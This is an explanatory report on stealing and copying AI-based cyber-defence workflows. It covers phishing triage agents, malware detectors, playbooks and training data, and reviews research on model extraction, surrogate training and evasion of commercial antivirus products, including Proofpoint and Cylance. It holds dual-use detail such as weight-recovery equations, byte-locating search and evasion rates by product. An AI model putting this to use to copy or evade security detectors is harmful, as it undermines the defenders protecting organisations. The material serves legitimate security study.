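# Theft of AI models and workflows used in cyber defence, and what competitors and states could learn from them

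## What is an AI security workflow, and which parts can be stolen?

Security teams use artificial intelligence to spot malicious files and emails, sort alerts from other tools, investigate intrusions and look for flaws in software. An AI security workflow is everything that carries out one such task: the models, their instructions, the tools they can call, the rules for responding, and the records of past work. Nearly all of it exists as files, settings or online services, so others can copy or use it while the owner still has the original. A competitor might want it to sell a similar product without paying for the research. A state or criminal group might want it to get past the defences or learn about the organisations that run them.

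These workflows mostly run in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of attack. Their main difficulty is the number of alerts, which *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts at tens of thousands a day, with a negligible fraction corresponding to real break-ins. Triage, the first check on an alert, either closes it or passes it to a more experienced analyst. A closed alert may never get a second look.

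### One email, from inbox to response

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email about an unpaid invoice, with a link to a file-sharing page. The clerk's company uses Microsoft Defender, a commercial security suite.

The message first goes through a detector, a model or product that labels a file, message or event as malicious or harmless. A detector usually produces a score, and a threshold determines what action follows. Microsoft's anti-phishing policies let the customer choose one of four levels. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or to get someone to open a harmful file. At level 1, the default, the severity of the action depends on the model's confidence that the message is phishing. At level 4, a message flagged with low confidence is treated the same as one flagged with near certainty. Each higher level is more likely to block legitimate mail, so the company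 has stayed at level 1. The invoice email scores too low for any action and reaches the clerk.

The clerk finds the email odd and presses the report button. This raises an alert, which starts a language-model agent that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, for example, can analyse the email's text, open its links and attachments in a safe environment to see what they do, examine screenshots, consult records of known threats, and search the company's other security data for related activity. The software that gives the language model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions is called the harness.

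The agent's memory holds corrections from the company's analysts. According to Microsoft's documentation for the current version, now named the Security Alert Triage Agent, an analyst who disagrees with a verdict can explain why in plain language and, after a preview, save the explanation as a "lesson" for similar emails. The agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms, leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat, and writes out its reasons in both cases.

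How well a phishing triage agent works matters to anyone hoping to defeat it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment in which 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 reported emails, some with the agent's help and some without. Analysts with the agent found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and on how much of the mail was malicious. Most of the gain came from taking harmless emails out of the queue.

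In a random sample of emails that Microsoft's employees had reported, about 12% were malicious. On larger internal samples, the agent caught roughly 80% of malicious emails (its recall), and roughly 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious (its precision). At those rates, about 119 of every 1,000 reported emails are malicious, and the agent sends about 95 of them to an analyst and closes the other 24 or so as harmless. In normal use no analyst reviews those 24, and a review would not catch all of them. When Bono deliberately showed analysts a wrong "harmless" verdict on a malicious email, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. These measurements predate the product's general release, and Bono expected its accuracy to improve, but an attacker who could predict which emails the agent would judge harmless would face little human scrutiny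 afterwards.

The agent judges the invoice email malicious, and a playbook sets the response. A playbook is a written or coded sequence of steps for one kind of incident. Here it might call for deleting the message from other mailboxes, resetting the clerk's password and isolating the clerk's laptop. A person then approves the drastic steps, such as isolating the laptop. Playbooks vary widely in quality. According to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), written ones often run past 40 pages and contain vague actions that nobody can carry out directly. Others use open, machine-readable formats such as CACAO, so that software can run the steps and organisations can exchange them. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) cites an evaluation of 1,217 playbooks which found that organisations define the term differently.

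Products released in late 2026 extend this pattern well beyond email. Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of Microsoft Perception on 17 November and says its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. A second agent reconstructs the timeline of an attack, identifies the accounts and machines the intruder reached, and recommends a response. Another writes new detection rules, and a further group searches the customer's systems for routes an attacker could take. Playbooks in this product start and coordinate the agents, while security teams set priorities and approve critical actions. However, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview feature that shields unpatched systems and applies its controls without human approval during an active attack.

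### False positives and the room they leave

The invoice email got through because its score fell short of a threshold. Defenders set thresholds cautiously to limit false positives, which are harmless items that a detector labels malicious. Even a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 10,000 out of a million harmless files, and a person or an automated system has to deal with each one.

*EMBER* (2018), an open dataset for training detectors of Windows malware, included a small baseline detector that illustrates the trade-off between catching malware and avoiding false alarms. With a false positive rate just under 1%, it caught 98.2% of the malware. At a threshold of 0.871, the false positive rate fell below 0.1% and detection fell to about 93%. In a mix of a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, the looser setting would catch 982 malicious files and miss 18, but it would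 also raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The stricter setting would raise about 1,000 false alarms but miss 70 malicious files.

Many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1% (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, *EMBER2024*, 2025). The paper's baseline detector, trained on a newer and broader collection that includes Android, Linux and PDF files, caught 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

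Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a malicious file does not have to look harmless to get past a detector. Vendors set thresholds high to limit false alarms, because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones on a customer's machines. With a threshold of 0.871, a file can score 0.86, which the model rates as highly suspicious, and still pass. Changing a malicious file or message until the detector misses it is called evasion. An attacker who can see the score and the threshold knows how much change is enough. Anderson and colleagues also built an attack that needed neither, only the malicious-or-harmless label, though it succeeded less often than attacks that use more information.

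### The inventory

The email passed through most of the parts of the workflow that a thief could take. The detector's entry in the last column comes from Joyce and colleagues, who tested how a detector ages. The other entries are estimates based on how often the owner is likely to change each item.

| Asset | Where it sits | Rough size | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector weights | Vendor's servers, often customers' machines too | Under 100 kilobytes for the *EMBER* baseline; megabytes or more for others | Little loss over 12 weeks; weaker on new malware families |
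| Language-model weights | Developer's or cloud provider's servers; the user's own, if open-weight | About 18 gigabytes for nine billion weights; far more for the largest models | Months, until a better model appears |
| Decision thresholds | Customer's policy settings, or inside the detector | One number each | Whenever an administrator or vendor edits them |
| Instructions and lessons | Vendor's servers; the agent's memory in the customer's account | A few pages to some hundreds | Weeks to months |
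| Harness code | Vendor's code repository and servers | Thousands of lines or more | Slowly; it can outlive the model |
| Playbooks | Customer's security platform or shared documents | A few pages to more than 40 | A year or more; names and contacts sooner |
| Tool permissions | Customer's identity and access system | A few lines | When roles change |
| Labelled training data | Vendor's data stores | Millions of examples; tens of gigabytes or more | Months, as new malware families appear |
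| Test sets | Vendor's data stores | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples | Weeks for the hardest cases |
| Case records | Customer's security platform and audit logs | Grows daily | Days for a live case; years for some of the background |

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. Models vary widely in size. The *EMBER* baseline has fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and would fit in an email attachment. A language model with nine billion weights takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is a large but ordinary download.

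The settings next to a threshold can be more useful to a thief than the threshold itself. In Microsoft's policies, a customer can list up to 1,024 trusted senders and domains, and the policy never classifies their messages as impersonation attacks. A separate list names up to 350 people whom attackers are likely to impersonate. Someone who read both lists would know whom the company expects attackers to impersonate and which senders are exempt from the check. An agent's lessons can reveal similar information. One of Microsoft's sample corrections names the only provider that emails offering shared documents should come from, which would have been useful to whoever sent the clerk that invoice.

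Tsegai and colleagues provide the best evidence that a harness is worth stealing. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, and gave the same language model 1,247 alerts under five common ways of organising an investigation. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. In four of them, when the agent's searches for surrounding activity found nothing, it dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if the empty results proved there was no attack. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

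The researchers then built a harness that divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, one runs the searches, one challenges the verdict independently of the first agent's reasoning, and one judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same language model, missed attacks fell to 3.1%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from a previous best of 0.744 to 0.958. The share of alerts going to human analysts also rose, to 18.4%. A nine-billion-weight open-weight model, which anyone may download, scored 0.952 in the same harness, so a thief who took only the harness might not need the original model. The size of the gain may not carry over to other attacks, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Unlike this public design,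 a vendor's equivalent, built through months of similar trial and error, is normally kept private.

A stolen test set is valuable partly because a harness of this kind needs one. The finding that self-review does harm depended on having labelled alerts to replay. For malware, the most sensitive test files are the ones that detectors miss. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 products, had caught at first. In a later scan, at least 30 days after the first, five or more unrelated products flagged each file. A vendor's private list of the files its product currently misses would help attackers evade that product, but the list would soon go out of date.

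Training data stays useful for longer and is harder to replace. The training portion of the dataset from Joyce and colleagues describes 2,626,000 files with 2,568 numbers each, which comes to about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The labels are the hardest part to reproduce. The researchers looked up each file's scan results within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later, to give antivirus products time to catch up, and discarded files that were still ambiguous. Someone who steals the labels avoids that wait. Large security companies also collect fresh malware from their own customers' machines, a supply that outsiders lack. The data ages, although less steadily than one might expect. The detector performed well on files from the 12 weeks after its training period, most of which belonged to known families or resembled them. It did worse on 75 families absent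 from its training data, though part of the drop in the score reflects the small share of malware in that test.

The size of case records is the hardest to estimate. They hold the alert, the evidence, the verdict and the agent's written reasons, and products now keep more of these records in one place. Microsoft made case management and playbooks generally available in Defender in November 2026 and is previewing 90 days of built-in data retention.

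### Taking, copying and using

News reports and company statements use the word "theft" for three events that leave the owner in quite different positions.

Exfiltration is the movement of files or data out of an organisation without permission, and it gives the thief the files themselves. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the owner cannot see it, and changing passwords afterwards does not recover the weights. Nor does it recover a stolen playbook or test set, although the owner can at least rewrite a playbook.

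Someone can copy a model's behaviour without stealing a file by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a new model on the pairs. This is called model extraction, or usually distillation when the target is a language model, and the new model is called a surrogate. The copier may be a paying customer with a valid login. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that queries cannot recover the exact weights of a typical neural network. Doubling the numbers that feed into one unit of such a network and halving the numbers that carry its output onward leaves every answer the same. Many different sets of weights therefore behave identically, and queries can at best recover one of them. The copier also learns only what the answers reveal, so sending the clerk's company a thousand test emails would expose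 something of its detector but very little of its playbooks.

An outsider can use a workflow without copying any of it. With the login of the clerk's triage agent, they could read reported emails or test phishing messages until the agent classified one as harmless. The access ends when the owner revokes the login, but that can take a while. If a customer runs the agent under an ordinary user account, Microsoft recommends a distant expiry date, because the agent stops working when its authentication lapses. Microsoft prefers a dedicated agent identity with only the permissions the job requires. A list of those permissions is much less harmful in an outsider's hands than a stolen login, because it shows what the agent can access without granting that access.

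One intrusion can involve all three. An attacker may use a stolen login first to run a model, then to query it at length, and finally to find the server that holds its weights.

### Two aims of copying

People who copy a model do not all want the same copy. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft for economic gain from reconnaissance, in which the copy serves to prepare an attack on the original. A rival seller wants accuracy, a copy that does the job well. An evader wants fidelity, a copy that gives the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones. For an input x with correct label y, the two quantities are

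accuracy = Pr[copy(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[copy(x) = target(x)]

Fidelity is usually measured by agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same answer.

Suppose a detector labels 950 of 1,000 emails correctly. A copy that always gives the same label as the detector has 100% agreement with it but 95% accuracy, because it repeats all 50 mistakes. A second copy makes only 30 mistakes, all on emails that the original labels correctly. Its accuracy is 97%, but its agreement with the original is only 92%. A seller would prefer the second copy, but it is nearly useless to an evader because it correctly flags the malicious emails that the original lets through.

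How well a copy appears to match its target also depends on the test inputs. A seller cares about ordinary mail and files, while an evader works with malicious files that have been deliberately altered. Two models that agree on everyday inputs can disagree on altered files, so a high agreement figure from ordinary files may overstate what an evader has gained. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks always give the same answer is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights in hand, so there is no known efficient general way to check that a copy is perfect. In practice, a claim that a surrogate matches its target rests on agreement over a chosen sample. For a malware detector, the first thing to check is whether that sample included files altered to evade it.

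## Can a malware detector be copied by questioning it?

Anyone who can submit files to a malware detector can record its verdicts and, with enough of them, train an imitation. How closely the imitation matches the detector depends largely on how much information each answer contains. A simple detector that returns a numerical score can be copied exactly with relatively few queries. Antivirus products usually answer only "malicious" or "harmless", so copying one takes far more queries and some guesswork about how the product works.

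### Solving for the weights

The simplest target is a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. In symbols,

logit(p) = w·x + b

where x holds the d features, w holds their weights, b is the constant, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) turns the probability back into the total. The copier chooses x and sees p, so every answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknown numbers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that d + 1 queries are therefore both necessary and sufficient, provided that no query merely repeats what the others already establish.

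An imaginary email detector uses two features, the number of links and whether the sender is new (1) or known (0). Someone trying to copy the detector sends it three emails.

| Links | New sender | Score returned | logit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0474 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0998 | −2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first email gives b = −3.0. Adding one link raises the total by 0.8, so the weight on links is 0.8, and the weight on a new sender is 1.5. The copier can now work out the detector's score for any email without sending it. Two links from a new sender give a total of 0.1 and a score of 0.52, while one link from the same sender gives a score of 0.33. If the threshold is 0.5, the copier knows that the second link gets the email flagged. If the third email had contained two links from a known sender, the copier could have calculated its score from the first two emails,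 and the weight on new senders would still be unknown.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of two-class models. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same label as its target on all the inputs they tested. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries needed depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of expensively labelled files is no harder to copy than one of the same size trained on a few hundred.

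A neural network's answers also give the copier equations, but these are nonlinear, so the copier has to search for weights that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised that to 99.96%.

Decision trees need a different approach because their scores jump from one value to another. Tramèr and colleagues used each distinct score to identify the branch an input had reached, then changed one feature at a time to find where the branch ended. They made exact copies of two trees on the commercial service BigML, using 1,150 queries for one and 4,013 for the other. Each was a single tree, however. The *EMBER* baseline detector adds up the outputs of many trees, so its scores do not reveal the branches as clearly.

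Two obstacles make these methods hard to use against an antivirus product. The product normally does not reveal its score, although an email filter that exposed its scores made the 2019 attack known as Proof Pudding possible. The copier also does not know which features the product extracts from a submitted file, so even with the score they could not write down x.

### Working from labels alone

A label reveals only which side of the threshold an input falls on. In the two-feature example, the threshold is a straight line across a chart of links against sender. If the features vary smoothly, a copier can locate a point on that line by starting with one flagged input and one that passed, then repeatedly testing the midpoint to halve the gap between them. Doubling both weights and the constant changes the scores but not the labels, so the copier cannot use labels to distinguish the doubled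 model from the original.

The label-only attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations. Hiding the score therefore makes a model considerably harder to copy, but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers have since made further progress on exact recovery. In a common type of neural network, each internal unit is either off or passing a signal on, and the border between two labels bends wherever a unit switches. A copier who finds enough of these bends can reconstruct the network's weights one layer at a time. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gave the first complete demonstration of this on trained networks using only labels. The target networks classified small images and had four or six hidden layers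 of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

That is very small for a neural network, and the attack on each six-layer model used the locations of 400,000 bends. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, can send any list of numbers as input, and faces a network that computes at high precision. None of these assumptions holds for an antivirus product, which accepts only files and combines several kinds of detection in a design the vendor keeps private.

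Anyone copying such a product therefore trains a surrogate, whose design and features need not match the target's. In *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) copied a research detector that read raw bytes. They converted each file into a picture and retrained part of a public image classifier on the target's labels. This surrogate agreed with the target on 88.65% of files that neither had trained on, compared with 80.11% for a surrogate with the same design and inputs as the target. When the target was the *EMBER* baseline, however, the matching design did best, with 97.1% agreement compared with 89.9% for the next best.

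Those percentages need some care because about 83% of the files used to compare the byte-reading detector with its copies were malware. A program that called every file malicious would also have agreed with the target on roughly 80% of them.

### Choosing which files to submit

Collecting labels takes time and can attract attention. Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, points out that a stream of nearly identical files may lead a vendor to detect or slow down whoever is sending them. The copier also can't easily make new examples by altering old ones, as one can by rotating a photograph, because a program with its bytes shuffled probably won't run. With limited queries and a fixed collection of files, it makes sense to submit the files whose labels will improve the surrogate most.

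This is active learning, a form of training in which the model under construction helps to choose its own examples. The copier labels a small random batch by querying the target and trains a first surrogate on it. The surrogate then scores all the files that remain, and the copier submits those it is least sure about, adds the new labels to the training data and trains again. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

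H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the surrogate's estimated probability that a file is malicious. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1, its maximum. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.08, and a query would probably just confirm what the surrogate already predicts. Files near 0.5 lie close to the surrogate's own border between the two labels, where a few answers can move that border a long way.

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) first tried to copy three research detectors whose designs were public. With up to 25,000 queries, the best copies agreed with the originals on 97.8% to 99.1% of test files. For the two detectors trained on a collection of 20 million files, about 13,000 queries were enough to reach 99% agreement. When the researchers used files from a different collection, the best agreement fell to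 about 96%, so someone copying a detector has an advantage if their files resemble the vendor's.

### Four antivirus products, 4,000 queries each

Rigaki and Garcia then queried four commercial antivirus products, which they did not name. They chose them from the top of an independent ranking because the vendors said they used machine learning. Each product ran in a virtual machine disconnected from the internet and scanned files without executing them. The products ran on the researchers' own computers, so the vendors could not have seen the queries.

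The limit was 4,000 queries per product. Of these, 800 were for files used to check the surrogate during training, 400 were for the initial batch, and the rest were split into four rounds of 700. The most successful surrogate also trained on the public *EMBER* data, which is already labelled and so needed no queries. Its training gave 80% of the weight to the product's answers and 20% to the public labels.

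The results below are for this type of surrogate. "Altered" means malware that GAMMA, an existing automated attack, had modified so that the surrogate was more likely to classify it as harmless.

| Product | Product's own accuracy | Surrogate's best agreement | Unaltered malware caught, offline | Altered malware caught, offline | Altered malware caught, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 98.20% | 97.37% | 89.0% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
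| AV2 | 99.94% | 99.00% | 100% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| AV3 | 99.47% | 98.58% | 77.1% | 47.7% | 82.1% |
| AV4 | 96.91% | 96.93% | 82.5% | 76.6% | 99.9% |

Agreement was high for all four products, mostly because of the public data. A surrogate of similar design trained without that data never exceeded 83% agreement. Choosing files by active learning instead of at random raised agreement by only about half a percentage point for three products and one and a half points for AV4. Submitting all 140,000 available files, 35 times the budget, also made almost no difference.

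The altered files evaded detection much less often than those agreement figures might suggest. Offline, AV1 and AV3 missed more than 40% of them, but AV1 had already missed 11% of the same malware before it was altered, and AV3 had missed 23%. AV2 and AV4 performed well. A second attack program, MAB, had less effect on AV1 and AV3, and the products caught at least 68% of its files. When AV3 and AV4 could consult the vendor's servers over the internet, they regained most or all of the detection rate they had lost against GAMMA.

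Attacking the antivirus products directly produced more evasive files than using a surrogate, but it was slow, and the researchers stopped one run against AV4 after 24 hours. Files altered to pass free, public research detectors got past the antivirus products about as often as files altered to pass the surrogates. Rigaki and Garcia argue that fixed public models will fall behind as malware changes. That is plausible, but their experiment gives an evader little reason to prefer a surrogate over a public model.

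The surrogates would also have disappointed a rival seller, because the researchers set them to allow false positives on 1% of harmless files, whereas the products flagged between 0% and 0.4% in the same test.

### What a high agreement figure leaves out

AV2 had the closest copy and was also among the hardest to evade. Its high accuracy, shown in the accuracy column, helps to explain this. A flawless detector built without querying AV2 would have agreed with it whenever AV2 was right, which was on 99.94% of the files. That is more often than the surrogate agreed with it. A flawless detector would also have agreed with AV1 and AV3 more often than their surrogates did. When a product is nearly always right, much of the agreement comes from both models recognising ordinary malware, and very little of it concerns the product's mistakes.

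A second problem, which would remain even if the product made plenty of mistakes, is that a surrogate can match the product's labels while relying on different features. Suppose a product flags a family of malware because of one short sequence of bytes, and files in that family are also compressed and lack a publisher's signature. A surrogate trained on the product's labels may learn to look for compression and missing signatures, and on ordinary files it will give the right answer almost every time. Altering the byte sequence would get a file past the product, though the surrogate would still flag it. An attacker who relied on the surrogate might disguise the compression instead, which would get the file past the surrogate but not the product.

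### Finding the bytes that matter

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tried to recover this missing information. Their system, AVHunter, uses queries to find which bytes a verdict depends on, then trains a surrogate to predict both the verdict and the location of those bytes. They applied it to 11 products, including Microsoft's Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, McAfee and the open-source ClamAV. As with the four anonymous products, they could see only whether each product flagged a file.

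The search uses repeated halving, like the search for a threshold. Blanking out part of a flagged file and scanning it again shows whether the verdict depended on that part. A one-megabyte file holds 1,048,576 bytes, or 2²⁰, so if each query halves the stretch being searched, 20 queries narrow it to a single byte. Checking bytes one at a time could take a million queries. Yang and colleagues, who used no files larger than a megabyte, measured an average of 19.20 queries per decisive byte, as expected for a stretch of about 600 kilobytes. Many files had more than one decisive byte, and the search averaged 66.53 queries and 1.91 seconds per file.

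In 93.26% of the malware examined, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 small parts of the file. The researchers could check the method on ClamAV because its detection rules are public. For 96.64% of samples, they could trace the triggered rule to a particular place in the file, and in 97.39% of those cases the bytes found by AVHunter overlapped with that place. They could not do this check for the ten commercial products, so the evidence there is indirect.

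The full dataset contained 241,070 files, half malicious and half harmless, and the researchers trained one surrogate per product on five-sixths of it. On the remaining files, the surrogates' verdicts matched the products' 97.43% of the time on average. The two best surrogate designs from Rigaki and Garcia, trained on the same files, reached 94.67% and 94.50%. The regions that AVHunter's surrogates marked made up 0.05% of the bytes but contained 85.07% of the decisive points. Precision averaged 64.29% and was 36.39% for Defender, so many of the marked regions contained no decisive byte that the search had found.

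This time the agreement figure is evidence that the surrogates copied the products' mistakes. The products labelled 91.46% of the test files correctly on average, so a flawless detector would have agreed with them much less often than the surrogates did. Even if every disagreement fell on a file that the product had got wrong, the surrogates would still have reproduced about 70% of the errors. One product, F-Prot, was right on only 66.22% of the files. Its surrogate was right on 65.73% and agreed with it on 97.88%.

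To test whether the marked regions mattered, Yang and colleagues altered malware only in those regions and submitted it to the actual products. On average, 83.78% of the altered files evaded detection. They compared this with two general-purpose attacks, GAMMA and MalGuise, which used the same surrogates but received only their verdicts, not the locations of the regions. GAMMA got 9.43% of files past the products and MalGuise 20.87%. Knowing which regions to alter accounts for a large part of the difference, although the methods also alter files in different ways.

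The researchers also ran the reverse test, placing marked regions from malware in harmless programs. This caused false alarms in nine of the 11 products, and an average of 81.33% of the modified programs set off an alarm in those nine. Vendors have reason to worry about this even if no malware gets through, because an antivirus product that deletes legitimate software can do serious damage.

| Product | Surrogate's agreement | Altered malware that got through | Harmless programs made to raise an alarm |
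|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 96.76% | 75.01% | 93.41% |
| Windows Defender | 97.29% | 82.15% | 97.72% |
| Kaspersky | 98.33% | 86.10% | 55.09% |
| ESET | 98.17% | 85.14% | None |
| Avast | 97.20% | 79.93% | 99.95% |
| AVG | 97.20% | 80.08% | 99.91% |
| Dr.Web | 97.76% | 92.47% | 99.94% |
| Vba32 | 95.82% | 90.84% | 51.42% |
| Ikarus T3 | 98.38% | 75.02% | 50.81% |
| F-Prot | 97.88% | 85.80% | None |
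| McAfee | 96.93% | 89.05% | 83.71% |

Agreement poorly predicts the figures in the other two columns. Ikarus had the closest copy, yet only ClamAV let through a smaller share of altered malware. Vba32 had the least faithful copy and let through a larger share than nine other products.

Yang and colleagues also tested the finished surrogates without the information about where the decisive bytes were. Average agreement with the real products on ordinary files fell from 97.43% to 89.79%, but the share of altered malware that the surrogates flagged fell from 89.86% to 55.95%. The copy of F-Prot still agreed with the product on 89.39% of ordinary files but flagged only 13.58% of altered malware. Part of the drop may have occurred simply because the surrogates were trained with the location information. Agreement was measured on unaltered files, and the researchers do not report whether the real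 products would have given the same verdicts on the altered malware, so how closely the copies match the products on altered files is still partly an open question.

The number of queries is the biggest practical difference from the earlier work. The dataset contains about 120,000 malicious files, and at 66.53 queries each, mapping them would take roughly eight million queries per product, about 2,000 times Rigaki and Garcia's limit. This was feasible because the products ran on the researchers' own machines with no limit on the number of scans. At 1.91 seconds per file, the work would take under three days. A vendor whose detector runs only on its own servers could count or slow such queries, though this would somewhat inconvenience legitimate users.

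AVHunter also tested only static scanning, in which a product inspects a file without running it. The product may still catch malware that passes this check, either when the malware runs or when the product consults the vendor's cloud service, which made a large difference for AV3 and AV4. The 83.78% is the share of files that passed one layer of defence, and the share that would infect a protected computer that is online is probably lower.

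The malware tested may have made the products look more dependent on short byte patterns than they are with new threats. Much of it came from research collections published in 2020 and 2021, so by 2026 vendors had had years to write specific rules for those files. Yang and colleagues also stopped at 20 decisive points per file, and they note that machine-learned detection can spread a verdict over many more bytes, which makes this kind of search much harder. AVHunter's results are strongest for the rule-like parts of antivirus products, and they don't show that every learned model inside those products is equally easy to map.

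An altered file is useful to an attacker only if it still works. The researchers tested 48 altered files, and 44 still ran properly. If those 48 were a random sample, the true share of altered files that still run could plausibly be from 80% to 97%. The evasion rates count every file that got past a product, whether or not it still ran.

### How long a copy stays useful

The surrogates still closely matched the antivirus products after seven months, even though vendors update their products constantly. Yang and colleagues compared the original surrogates with later versions of seven of the products, leaving out the other four because they were offline tools or had been discontinued. Average agreement fell from 97.53% at the start to 96.39% after three months and 95.94% after seven. Agreement with Windows Defender fell most, from 97.29% to 95.00%, while agreement with ESET fell by only 0.21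 percentage points.

Altered files lost their effect somewhat faster, but routine updates still removed only a small part of what the copies had revealed. The researchers rescanned the malware they had altered at the beginning, using the updated products. The average share that got through fell by 7.26 percentage points over the seven months, and by 16.08 points for Defender and 14.20 for ClamAV. The false alarm rate for harmless programs carrying marked regions also fell, from 91.00% to 83.79%.

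However, all of these tests reused the original files. They show that the products changed little in how they treated malware they had already encountered, but they are weaker evidence about malware that appeared during the seven months. Joyce and colleagues found that detectors generally do worse on families absent from their training data, and a copy would have the same weakness in predicting a vendor's verdicts on families it wasn't trained on. An evader working with an established family might get many months of use from a copied detector, but one working with newer malware would need to keep querying the product and retraining the copy.

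## What have people learned from security products with exposed scores or files?

Someone who sees only an antivirus product's verdicts has to guess how it works, but a few security products have exposed much more. An email filter from Proofpoint wrote its scores into the messages it checked, and researchers used them to learn which words improved an email's score. Cylance's antivirus product kept its neural network on customers' computers, and researchers who studied it learned to fool it with text copied from elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR kept its behavioural rules on customers' computers, and researchers who read them found a way to switch off about half of them at once.

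### Proof Pudding

Proofpoint Email Protection showed how it had scored each message for spam in an email header, a line of technical information that mail programs normally hide from the reader. Customers used the header to check the results in other software. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at Silent Break Security, used those scores to copy part of the filter.

They first needed a collection of emails and the scores the filter had given them. A sender can't normally see the headers, including the score, that a filter adds to someone else's mail. But a message to an address that doesn't exist may pass through the filter, reach the company's mail server and come back as undeliverable with those headers attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists these returned messages among the conditions for the attack.

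*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the next step, which was to train a copycat model on the scored emails. As with other detectors, the scores gave the copy more information to learn from than verdicts alone would have.

AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI flaws, explains that the filter gave each word a numerical value and treated a message as spam if its overall score was too low. The copy had learned an approximation of those values, so Pearce and Landers could use it to find high-scoring words without sending more mail. They then wrote malicious emails using those words, and the live filter missed them.

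MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official public record of the flaw, appeared in March 2020. Neither that record nor Proofpoint's reply gives the share of these emails that got through, so it is hard to say how much the copy helped. Neither mentions criminal use, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a MITRE case study, classifies the case as an exercise.

### How far Proofpoint's reply goes

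Proofpoint acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection but rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said the exposed number was an interim score from an engine called MLX, and that the product did not use this score directly to block spam. It also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of customers also used a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. MLX looked only for spam, and other parts of the product dealt with viruses and malware.

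The second engine is the best of these answers, because a copy trained on messages to invented recipients would reveal little about a score that depends on who the real recipient is. It doesn't help customers who had only MLX, though, and Proofpoint doesn't say how many there were.

The point about the interim score is weaker. If the score contributes to the final decision, wording that improves it will usually improve the email's chances, and Proofpoint does not say how much it contributed. The five-minute updates are also less reassuring than they sound, because they concern the rules, and Proofpoint does not say how often the values that MLX gave to words changed. Copies of antivirus products stayed accurate for months despite constant updates. A fraudulent invoice can do damage without malware, although the flaw did not affect a separate product that Proofpoint sold against targeted attacks.

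Proofpoint recommended that customers configure the filter to reject mail for unknown recipients, which stops the returned messages. Customers could also remove the header without affecting the filter's core function, but the company described this as optional. Where the header remained, anyone with access to a mailbox behind the filter, including an intruder with an employee's password, could still collect scores from the mail it received.

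### Cylance and the online game

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to judge whether programs were malicious, and stored the network on each customer's computer. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019) describes how researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging, as a buyer could, and found that the product recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless.

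The file containing the model was encrypted, but they could use it without decrypting it. They wrote a small program that loaded the model through the product's own scoring component, which gave them a private copy of the detector with no limit on queries. By studying the code, they learned that the detector reduced each file to 7,000 features, combined those into 256 numbers, combined these into another 256, and produced a single score.

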